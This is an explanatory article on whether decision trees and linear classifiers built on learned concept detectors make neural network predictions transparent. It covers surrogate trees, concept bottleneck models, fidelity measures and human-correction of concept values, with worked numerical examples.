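# Decision trees and linear classifiers on learned concept detectors: do they make neural network predictions transparent?

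## What is a simple classifier built on concept detectors?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Such networks are accurate on many tasks, but they compute labels through layers of numbers that have no names, and people who rely on the labels often want reasons for them. One family of methods in explainable artificial intelligence translates these numbers into properties that people already have words for, such as "wheel" or "striped chest", and uses those properties as inputs to a second classifier that is simple enough to write out and read. The second classifier is usually a decision tree or a linear model.

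Most of this work concerns images, but the same method can also be applied to text. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built one classifier that separates two species of sparrow by their plumage and another that separates fraudulent from legitimate emails by properties such as "time pressure".

### The feature extractor and the head

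An image classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The extractor, which is much larger, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The head turns the features into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. In symbols, f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the image, h the extractor and g the head. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features for each image. Its head is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the features. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the head has about two million weights.

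A weighted sum is easy to follow, but seeing the weights does not always help people predict which image the network will score highest. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They showed annotators the weights of five features that a head used for a class, with pictures of what activates each feature. Without naming the class, they asked which of three photographs fitted it best. With an ordinary dense head, in which every feature counts towards every class, annotators picked the photograph that the network scored highest in 35.6% of tasks, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

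Readers who look first at the features with the largest weights can also be misled about what a classifier depends on. In a classifier that sorts texts into positive and negative, Wong and colleagues kept only the five features with the largest weights, and accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, close to chance. When they removed those five and kept all the others, accuracy was still 91.3%, so the classifier hardly depended on them.

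Their remedy was a sparse head, which sets most weights to zero and keeps 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class. The annotators' success rate rose to 63.0%, but the reader must still work out what each remaining feature stands for. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) criticizes sparse heads because their features remain uninterpretable even when the weights are few.

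Heatmaps, another common kind of explanation, show which pixels influenced a label but not which property of those pixels mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ResNet-50 that labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". Its concept analysis pointed to "dirt" and "ski pants". These concepts make the mistake understandable, since ski pants are common in photographs of people clearing snow.

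### Concepts and their detectors

A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it mathematically as a function that assigns each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between when the concept is partly present. A concept detector is a function that estimates whether, or how strongly, a concept is present, using either the input itself or the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for that input. The estimate can be wrong. Bogani and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses a sparrow's striped chest, and the classifier then names the wrong species.

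A concept is hard if its detector outputs yes or no, and soft if its detector outputs a probability or some other score. A threshold turns a soft concept into a hard one. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 for "wheel" both become "yes". Soft scores preserve that difference, but they can also carry information about the label that the concept's name does not cover, which researchers call leakage.

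One of the four usual ways to obtain a detector is to fit a linear probe, a linear classifier on the network's activations, to labelled examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes such a method. To build a detector for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (some of the paper's experiments used only 30) and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and fits the probe to separate the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to the dividing boundary is called the concept activation vector. A new image gets a soft score from how far its activations lie in that direction, or a hard score from which side of the boundary they fall on. Because the procedure produces a vector even for pictures with nothing in common, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and accept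 a concept only if its measured effect on the network's prediction of the class stays consistent.

Factorisation needs no labelled concepts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) arranges the activations from many images in a table V and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, V ≈ S·P. Each row of P is a direction in the space of activations, and S records how strongly each direction is present at each position in each image. Each direction is a candidate concept, which a person names by looking at the images that score highest on it. When Fel and colleagues factorised the activations for crops of images that their network had labelled "chain saw", the directions seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree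 trunk.

A third source of concept detectors is a vision-language model, usually CLIP, which maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space so that a photograph lies close to text that describes it. The detector for "striped chest" is then the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the image's vector and the phrase's vector, the formula that *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives for this family of methods. This works directly only when CLIP's image encoder is also the feature extractor. To extend the method to other networks, Oikarinen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 list the important features of each class, scored every training image against every listed concept with CLIP, and then fitted a linear projection of the network's own features so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for one concept. They discarded concepts that matched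 poorly, and their ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent activations using a few active features out of many. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained one on CLIP's image features. Its hidden layer is much wider than its input. The training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activity of the hidden units, which drives most of them to zero for any given image. Each hidden unit has a vector that is added to the reconstruction in proportion to the unit's activity. Rao and colleagues name each unit with whichever of 20,000 common English words has the CLIP vector closest to the unit's vector. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders.

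The likely errors depend on which of these sources the detectors come from. Probes and text matching start with a named concept and search for activations that fit it, but the network may not represent that concept at all. Factorisation and sparse autoencoders start with patterns that do occur in the activations, so the likely error is giving a pattern the wrong name.

### Trees and linear models on the same three concepts

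A decision tree assigns a label by a sequence of tests. Each test concerns one concept, each outcome leads along a branch to another test or to a leaf, and each leaf holds a label. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest route, and the decision path for an input is the sequence of tests from the root to the leaf that gives its label. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, obtained a tree in which the presence of a wheel indicates a car, and an eyebrow without a wheel indicates a person. With an invented test for fur added below these, a complete tree of depth three might run as follows:

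- wheel present: car
- wheel absent, eyebrow present: person
- wheel and eyebrow absent, fur present: dog
- all three absent: flower

A linear model computes a score for every class instead. The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. These invented weights use the same three concepts:

| Class | Constant | Wheel | Eyebrow | Fur |
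|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| person | 0 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| dog | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| flower | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the detectors find a wheel and an eyebrow in a photograph of a driver. The tree predicts "car" after one test, without testing for an eyebrow. The linear model also counts the eyebrow, but "car" still wins, with a score of 5 − 1 = 4 against −1 + 3 = 2 for "person". Now suppose the detectors find an eyebrow and fur but no wheel in a portrait of someone holding a dog. The tree predicts "person", while the linear model predicts "dog", by 3 to 1. The two classifiers agree on the other seven of the eight possible combinations of hard concepts.

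A linear model multiplies soft concept scores by its weights directly, while a decision tree has to compare a score with a threshold at each test.

### Imitating a network or replacing its head

A tree or weighted sum can serve two different purposes. One is to act as a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the predictions of an existing network, which still makes the decisions. Chyung and colleagues built their tree as a surrogate for a ResNet-50. They ran images through the network, recorded the hard concepts that their detectors found in each image and the label that the network gave it, and fitted the tree to predict that label from the concepts. They did not use the true labels to fit the tree, because they wanted it to describe the network, including its mistakes.

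A replacement head makes the decisions in place of the network's own head. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, a network that computes its label only from a layer of named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify birds. In the bird model, a single linear layer uses 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to choose among 200 species. Because the label depends only on the concepts, a radiologist who thinks that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that value, and the model recomputes the grade. Changing a concept in a surrogate changes only the surrogate's output, not the network's decision.

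The form of a simple classifier doesn't show whether it is used to explain a network's predictions or to make them. Zhang and colleagues built a linear model on factorised concepts to explain a ResNet-50, then observed that the linear model could replace the network's final layers. They reported that this would lower accuracy by 2 to 5% with 30 or more concepts, but the explanation would then describe exactly the model that makes the decision. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) starts from the same factorised concepts but fits a surrogate decision tree instead of a linear model.

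Two measures go with the two jobs. Let D be a set of test inputs, y(x) the true label of input x, f(x) the network's label and s(x) the simple classifier's label. Writing # for "the number of":

accuracy of s = #{x in D : s(x) = y(x)} / #D

fidelity of s to f = #{x in D : s(x) = f(x)} / #D

A simple classifier's accuracy is how often its labels are correct, and its fidelity is how often they match the network's. Neither determines the other. If a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the classifier agrees with it on 91, the classifier's accuracy could be as low as 81%, if the network was right on all nine images where they disagree, or as high as 99%, if the classifier was right on all nine. High fidelity also does not show that the two use the same evidence to reach their labels.

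Zhang and colleagues use the second formula for classification and trace the measure to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1996. Other papers use the terms less consistently. Chyung and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 0.91 for a tree of depth five on four classes, but they measured it against the network's labels, so the figure is a fidelity. The "fidelity error" of Kůr and colleagues is the root-mean-square difference between the numerical outputs of the original model and those of its reconstruction from concepts, so it can be above zero even when the two models agree on every label.

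### Four questions inside the word "transparent"

Advocates of these classifiers often call them transparent or interpretable. The claim runs together four questions, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another:

1. Can a person follow the step from concepts to label?
2. Do the concept names match what the detectors measure?
3. Does the account match the original network?
4. Can people use it?

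Whether a person can follow the step from concepts to label depends largely on the classifier's size. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading participants. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has the same linear form, but it connects 112 attributes to 200 species, which takes 22,400 weights. Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, which is manageable for one class but adds up to at least 25,000 across ImageNet. Trees also grow quickly. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, while one of depth ten can have up to 1,024. A reader can follow the ten tests behind one decision in such a tree but can't survey the whole tree, so "simple" may describe only the individual decisions.

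A simple classifier explains little if its inputs are misnamed, and its accuracy is a poor guide to whether they are. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which every concept was known exactly. Detectors trained on visually different pictures of the same concepts were 98% accurate on pictures of that kind but 77% accurate on the task's images. A classifier trained on the detectors' outputs still got every label right. When the researchers replaced it with an ideal rule that treats each output as meaning what its name says, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained classifier evidently relied on information in the outputs other than the named concepts. On CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs, meaningless random projections of the network's features supported about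 the same accuracy as an equal number of named concepts.

Matching the original network is mainly a problem for surrogates. The tree of Chyung and colleagues has a fidelity of 0.91, so in about 9% of cases it explains a label that the network did not give. A replacement head avoids this problem because its weights or tests are the last step of the decision. But they describe the new model, which may behave differently from the original network. Both approaches explain the decision only from the concepts onward. A neural network still detects concepts such as "wheel" from the pixels, and that step remains unexplained.

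Testing usefulness requires studies with people, and the first results are mixed. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, with 363 participants, people classified 76% of emails correctly when working alone, 81% with the model's label, and 83% with the label and the detected concepts. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

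## How is a decision tree extracted from a trained network?

Once an analyst knows which concepts each image contains, an ordinary tree-learning algorithm can fit a surrogate tree to the network's labels. Identifying the concepts is harder, and researchers have done it in different ways. The three methods below date from 2018 to 2021. Researchers tested them on small tasks, with image networks that were standard at the time, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so these early results may not carry over to larger tasks.

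### One tree for a whole network

Chyung and colleagues needed two collections of images. Broden has more than 60,000 images with labels for about 1,190 concepts, including colours, materials and objects, mostly marked pixel by pixel. Natural Images has 6,899 photographs in eight classes (airplane, car, cat, dog, flower, fruit, motorbike and person) but no concept labels. The researchers trained their detectors on Broden and used them on Natural Images, in five steps:

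1. They ran the Broden images through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and recorded its activations. To shorten the lists of numbers, they averaged over positions in the image and kept only the main directions of variation.
2. They counted a concept as present in an image if any pixel carried its label. They dropped concepts with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left about 200.
3. For each remaining concept they trained a linear detector on the images that contained it and an equal number of randomly chosen images that did not. They discarded detectors with an accuracy below 0.75 on validation images.
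4. They ran the Natural Images photographs through the same network and applied the detectors to the activations. Each photograph became a list of ones and zeros, one for every concept.
5. They fitted a decision tree to predict the network's label for each photograph from its list.

They had first retrained the network's head on Natural Images and left all the earlier layers unchanged.

They repeated the procedure with activations from each of the network's four main blocks of layers. The third block, conv4_x, worked best. Its detectors had an average accuracy of 0.844, more of them passed the cut-off than those from any other block, and the trees built on them matched the network's predictions most often. Colours such as black, grey and white were the easiest concepts to detect, though the detectors for sky, building and head also did well.

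Agreement rose steeply as the researchers allowed deeper trees, then levelled off beyond about ten levels. On a reduced task with four classes (flower, dog, car and person, 3,499 photographs), it levelled off sooner, and the best trees reached the low 90s in percent. The depth-five tree with the "wheel" path to "car" and the "eyebrow" path to "person" comes from this task and agreed with the network on 91.34% of cases, roughly matching much deeper trees.

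Both paths look sensible, but "wheel" at a node only means that the wheel detector fired. An accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the images in each detector's training set contained the concept. Suppose a detector is right 75% of the time whether or not the concept is present, and 5% of the images in a collection contain it. Among 1,000 images, the detector fires on about 38 of the 50 that contain the concept and about 238 of the 950 that don't, so only 14% of its positive outputs are correct. With the third block's average accuracy of 0.844, the figure rises only to 22%.

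The tree can still make good use of such a detector, because it only requires an output that varies with the network's labels. An "eyebrow" detector that responds to faces in general would separate people from cars and flowers very well. Building the same explanation from random concepts is one way to test how much the named concepts contribute. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) proposes this as a sanity check, since explanations with random concepts should score as less faithful to the network. The surrogates that earlier work used to measure faithfulness failed this check. Chyung and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

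### How a tree chooses its tests

Chyung and colleagues used the default tree learner in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. According to the library's guide, *Decision Trees*, the learner is a version of the CART algorithm. At each node, starting from the top of the tree, it measures how well a test on each concept would separate the labels and keeps the best test. It then repeats the search in each of the two resulting groups until it reaches a depth limit or a group becomes too small to split. For soft concepts, it also chooses a threshold by trying the midpoints between neighbouring scores.

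One measure of how mixed a group of labels is, and so of how well a test separates them, is entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the group with each label, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when all the labels are the same and largest when each label occurs equally often. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by group size.

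Take 12 images, of which the network labels four "car", four "dog" and four "person". Each label has a share of 1/3, so the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. A perfect "wheel" detector fires on the four cars only. That group has an entropy of 0. The other group has four dogs and four people, which gives an entropy of 1. The average and the gain are

(4/12) × 0 + (8/12) × 1 = 0.667

1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

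Now suppose that the detector also fires on one of the people, perhaps because of a round hat. The group with a "wheel" has four cars and one person, and the other has four dogs and three people:

H(wheel) = −(4/5) log₂ (4/5) − (1/5) log₂ (1/5) = 0.722

H(no wheel) = −(4/7) log₂ (4/7) − (3/7) log₂ (3/7) = 0.985

(5/12) × 0.722 + (7/12) × 0.985 = 0.876

1.585 − 0.876 = 0.709 bits

One mistake in 12 images has cost the test more than a fifth of its gain.

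According to scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier*, entropy is an option, but the default is Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels. This is the chance that two images drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. In the example, it starts at 0.667. The perfect detector lowers it by 0.333 and the faulty one by 0.248, so Gini impurity ranks the detectors in the same order as entropy.

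The mistake can also change the order of the tests. Suppose that an "eyebrow" detector fires on the four people and nothing else. Its gain is 0.918 bits, which equals that of a perfect "wheel" detector and exceeds that of the faulty one. With the faulty detector, the algorithm therefore tests for an eyebrow first. This test sends all four people to "person", including the one in the round hat, and the "wheel" test then separates the cars from the dogs without error. The finished tree agrees with the network on all 12 images. A perfect "wheel" detector would allow a tree with the wheel test at the top, which also agrees with the network on all 12. But the two trees differ on a photograph of a driver in which both concepts are present. The tree with "wheel" at the top predicts "car", and the other predicts "person". The 12 images are not enough to determine which tree describes the network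 better.

Real trees have the same weakness. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. The algorithm also can't guarantee the best tree overall, because it picks the best test at each node without looking ahead. A concept near the root therefore separated the labels well in one sample with one set of detectors, but it may not be the concept that most affects the network's predictions.

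### A tree for a single prediction

A tree that covers every class grows large when there are many classes. In *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021) built a separate tree for each image instead. Their method, ACDTE, also finds its concepts automatically. Like the other two methods, it explains convolutional neural networks (CNNs).

To explain why a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "coast", ACDTE takes 1,000 random images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes that also forms part of Broden. It keeps the 100 whose activations are closest to those of the photograph. An existing segmentation model cuts these images into regions, and the network processes each region as if it were a whole image. A clustering algorithm then groups regions with similar activations, and each group becomes a candidate concept. ACDTE drops groups that are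 very small or come from only one or a few images. Beds, for example, appear in almost every photograph of a bedroom and form a group that ACDTE keeps, while lamps are too rare. Much as in the earlier procedure, ACDTE then trains a linear detector for each remaining group, turns each of the 100 images into a list of ones and zeros, and fits a tree to the network's labels for them.

The tree for the coast photograph has a depth of four, and the path to "coast" includes the tests "mountain present" and "sea present". The tree also supplies a counterfactual, which describes what would have to differ for the label to change. ACDTE looks at all the paths that end in another label, counts the tests on each that the image fails, and selects the path with the fewest. Elshawi and colleagues give two counterfactuals for the coast. If there were a mountain but no sea, the label would be "snowy mountain"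 with the concept "tree" present and "highway" with it absent. Only one of these can be the nearest by ACDTE's count, because the photograph already matches one of them on the concept "tree".

The rule comes from LORE, which *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced for tabular data such as loan applications. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. Either an income above 900 or a different job would be enough to reverse the tree's decision. Two other paths lead to approval, but each requires two changes.

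The original classifier may not respond to such changes the way the tree does. In the LORE experiments, which covered three datasets and several kinds of classifier, the tree and the classifier agreed on 96.2% of the cases to be explained. After the researchers changed each case as the counterfactual prescribed, the classifier gave the label that the tree had predicted only 58.8% of the time. *ReasonX* (2026), a more recent tool, answers questions about trees by turning their paths into linear constraints. Its answers apply to the original model only if the surrogate tree has high fidelity.

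Elshawi and colleagues did not report how often ACDTE's counterfactuals hold for the network. Checking them would take more work than checking a counterfactual about a loan application, because someone would have to remove the sea from the photograph and leave a believable picture.

They measured agreement between the tree and the network on 1,000 photographs from 30 of the 365 scene classes in the Places collection. With trees of depth ten, the tree's label for the photograph being explained matched the network's in 91% of cases. They call this measure "hit", and it comes closest to fidelity as defined above. Their own "fidelity" measure, 0.87 at the same depth, is an F1 score (which counts both missed and false labels) on the 100 images used to fit the tree, so it does not measure how well the tree predicts the network's labels for new images. Both figures rise with depth, so neither applies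 to a tree as small as the one for the coast.

ACDTE's concept detectors had an average accuracy of 0.97 in the network's fourth block, compared with the 0.844 that Chyung and colleagues reached in their best block. The two numbers measure different things, because a detector trained on Broden has to reproduce labels that people gave to images, while ACDTE's detectors only have to recover groups that a clustering algorithm already formed from the network's activations.

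In a study of thirty people, 87% found ACDTE's groups of regions more meaningful than random ones. In another task, they saw a photograph, its label and four concepts, three of them random, and were asked which concept contributed most to the label. On average, 85% chose the concept that ACDTE ranked highest. These results show that the concepts look reasonable to people, but they are weak evidence about the network, because anyone who knows what a street looks like can pick out the concept that belongs to "street" without knowing how the network recognises one.

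### Decision modes over object parts

The trees described so far imitate the network's labels and ignore how its last layers compute them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, started from that computation. The last convolutional layer of a network contains filters, each of which produces a map of where in the image some pattern occurs. The layers after it turn these maps into a score for the class. They consist of weighted sums and of units that replace negative values with zero, so for any single image the whole calculation comes down to approximately one weighted sum:

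y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b

Here y is the score, x₁ is the strength of the first filter's response, g₁ is the rate at which the score changes with that response, and b is a constant. The filter contributes g₁x₁ to the score. Weights such as g₁ differ from image to image because different units are set to zero. For instance, a standing bird may get its score mainly from filters for the head, and a flying bird from filters for the wings. When many images share a similar pattern of weights, the researchers call the pattern a decision mode.

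The algorithm builds one tree for each category, from the bottom up. In a tree for birds, each training image of a bird starts with its own leaf, which holds the weights for that image. The algorithm then merges nodes in pairs, giving each merged node a common pattern of weights, or mode, that omits filters that matter little. At every step it chooses the merger that does most to reduce the number of modes while still distinguishing birds from other images. Modes near the root end up general, and those near the leaves specific.

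To explain a new image, the method starts at the root of such a tree and at each node follows the branch whose weights are most similar to the weights for that image, rather than applying a yes-or-no test. It has to run the network to get the image's weights, so the tree cannot replace the network.

Each filter has to correspond to one body part for the explanation to mention heads and wings, but filters in ordinary networks usually respond to mixtures of parts and textures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the top convolutional layer, added another above it, and retrained the network with an extra penalty that pushes each filter to respond at a single place in the image, or nowhere if its part is missing. They then assigned each filter to a part, either by hand or by its distance from labelled landmarks such as the breast or tail. The penalty is incompatible with the skip connections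 in residual networks such as ResNet-50. The researchers used AlexNet and three VGG networks, and trained each to separate one animal category from random other images.

Their results show a trade-off between a short explanation and a faithful one. These are the averages for VGG-16 over 30 animal categories:

| Level of the tree | Number of modes | Overlap with the network's own contributions | Classification accuracy |
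|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |

The overlap compares each filter's contribution according to the tree with its contribution in the network, and would be 1 if they were identical. With about five modes, the tree classified nearly as well as the network, whose accuracy was 96.7%, but the filter contributions overlapped poorly. The overlap was much better with about 400 modes, but few people would read that many.

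The tree's explanations were more accurate for whole body parts. For birds, the researchers switched off all the filters for one part, such as the tail, and measured how much the network's score changed. The contributions given by the five or so top-level modes differed from these changes by an average of 1.3% of the score. Of the three evaluations, only this one intervened on the network itself.

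### What each method requires of the network

The three methods need quite different things before they can start:

| Method | What one tree explains | Changes to the network | Where the concepts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chyung and colleagues | all classes | none, apart from a head for the task | labels in Broden |
| Elshawi and colleagues | one prediction | none | regions with similar activations |
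| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | one category | new top layers and retraining | filters assigned to body parts |

All three methods need access to the activations, so none can explain a network that outsiders can only query for labels. Decision modes also require retraining the network, which is the most serious requirement because the retrained version might behave differently. A hospital could apply the first two methods directly to a network it already uses.

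Later work has mostly kept the plain tree and changed the concepts. TreeICE, for example, takes its concepts from factorised activations. *ConceptTree* (2026) applies a depth-seven scikit-learn tree to robot manipulation. The tree selects its tests by entropy and uses learned concepts to predict which skill the robot should use next.

### What a path can show about bias

Chyung et al. and Elshawi et al. both suggest that their trees could reveal unwanted bias. If a concept that should be irrelevant separates the classes, the network may have learned to depend on it. Neither group tested this on a network with a known bias.

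Consider an invented network that labels photographs of hospital staff, and a surrogate tree with a path from "long hair present" to "nurse". If the detector is accurate, the path shows that the network labels people with long hair "nurse" more often in these photographs, but not that it uses hair to do so. Most people with long hair in the photographs might be wearing blue tunics, and the network might depend on the tunics. One can test this by changing the hair, leaving the tunic as it is, and running the network again. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar test in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a generative model to make images with and without a concept and observing how the predictions change.

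A path without any suspicious concept is even weaker evidence. The tree can only test concepts that have a detector, and Chyung and colleagues reduced Broden's roughly 1,190 concepts to about 200 before they applied the accuracy cut-off. When a suspicious concept usually occurs with a harmless one, the tree may test only the harmless one. Bias that affects few images also has little influence on fidelity. If a network mislabels a group that makes up 3% of a collection, a tree that misses this can still agree with the network on 97% of the images.

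The explanation also depends on which images are used to find the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice with weighted sums of concepts, once using ADE20K and once using Pascal, another part of Broden. "Dog" was among the most important concepts for the class "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20K. For hockey arenas, the important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. An auditor who saw only one of these lists might suspect a bias that the other does not suggest. The experiment did not include trees, but a tree fitted to the same concept labels could have the same problem.

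They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five leading concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", were harder for a linear model to detect than "bathroom". This makes it doubtful that the network recognises a toilet first and infers the bathroom from it, which is how most people would read such an explanation.

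Someone who wants to hide a model's bias rather than find it can search for a surrogate that looks fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes this practice and measures unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. It counts a surrogate as fairwashing when it has high fidelity but much lower unfairness than the original model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) tested linear surrogates on four sets of tabular data about people. The surrogates had less than half the unfairness of the models they imitated, and their fidelity was above 92% on income data, 96% on marketing data, 81% on data about reoffending and 90% on credit data. The tree that Chyung and colleagues printed agreed with its network on 91.34% of cases, so its fidelity is within the range of these deliberately misleading surrogates.

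## How does a linear model on concepts replace the final layer?

Unlike a surrogate tree, a concept bottleneck model makes the decisions itself. Its formula is

label = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g the set of concept detectors and f the head. (In the earlier formula for an ordinary network, f was the whole classifier and g the head.) The head receives only the detectors' outputs, so two photographs with the same concept scores always get the same label.

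Koh and colleagues turned ordinary image networks into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. Their X-ray model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists had recorded these concepts for about 36,000 X-rays.

### Three ways to train the detectors and the head

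Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c and its true label y. Let L_C measure the error in the predicted concepts and L_Y the error in the predicted label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting g and f.

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

g minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y)

The head learns from true concepts only. In use it receives the detectors' outputs, including mistakes that it never met in training.

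Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the outputs of the finished detectors:

f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

The head can now allow for the detectors' habits, for example by giving little weight to one that often fires wrongly.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

λ sets how heavily training weights concept errors relative to label errors. With a very large λ, the result approaches sequential training. With λ at zero, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. At values in between, a detector can deviate from its concept where that improves label prediction, which is one source of leakage.

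Koh and colleagues measured these errors on new images:

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds given the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The arthritis figure is a root-mean-square error in grades. The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the smallest drop under joint training.

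The bottleneck also helped when the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of scenery for training and another for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of cases, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so a detector for "black wings" is trained on many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them.

### Heads that are neural networks

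The formula f(g(x)) restricts the head's input but doesn't require the head to be simple. The bird model has a linear head, but the X-ray model's is a three-layer neural network. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) states that standard concept bottleneck models use neural networks as heads, and describes an experiment whose head had one hidden layer of 128 units. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) lists both linear layers and neural networks as typical heads.

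In a linear head, a bone spur adds the same amount to the score for every patient, and one weight gives that amount. In a head with a hidden layer, the effect of a spur can depend on every other concept. A spur might raise the grade when the joint space is narrow but hardly change it when the space is wide. A radiologist can still change the spur's value and see how the grade changes, but the result holds only for that patient's combination of concepts, and ten yes-or-no concepts already allow 1,024 combinations.

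In the X-ray experiments, correcting concepts by hand reduced errors less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head with a linear one, although the errors before any correction were similar. The researchers could not explain this. One possible reason is that the signs of arthritis don't combine additively, so a linear head can't make full use of correct concept values.

### Correcting one concept by hand

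An intervention replaces a detector's output with a value that a person supplies and recomputes the label. Suppose a linear head chooses among three birds using three soft concepts, with these invented weights and no constants:

| Bird | Red body | Black wings | Crest |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet tanager | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| cardinal | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| crow | −3 | 3 | −1 |

A photograph shows a scarlet tanager, which has a red body, black wings and no crest. Glare on the wings misleads one detector, and ruffled feathers slightly mislead another. The scores are 0.9 for a red body, 0.1 for black wings and 0.3 for a crest. Each concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight:

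| Bird | Red body | Black wings | Crest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet tanager | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| cardinal | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| crow | −2.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

The model predicts "cardinal". The red body contributes most to the "cardinal" score, but it contributes just as much to the "scarlet tanager" score, so it doesn't affect which of the two scores higher. An explanation that lists only the contributions to the predicted class would not show this.

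A birdwatcher now sees that the wings are black and changes that score from 0.1 to 1:

| Bird | Red body | Black wings | Crest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet tanager | 1.8 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 5.2 |
| cardinal | 1.8 | −2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| crow | −2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The label changes to "scarlet tanager". It would have changed as soon as the score for black wings passed 0.3, where the two totals are equal. An intervention like this shows how the model depends on its own concept score, but not what would happen if the bird itself had different wings.

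To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced detector outputs with the recorded concept labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its head had learned from true concepts. A jointly trained model with a very small λ got slightly worse with the true values, because its head had learned to use scores that meant something else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) links such drops in performance to leakage.

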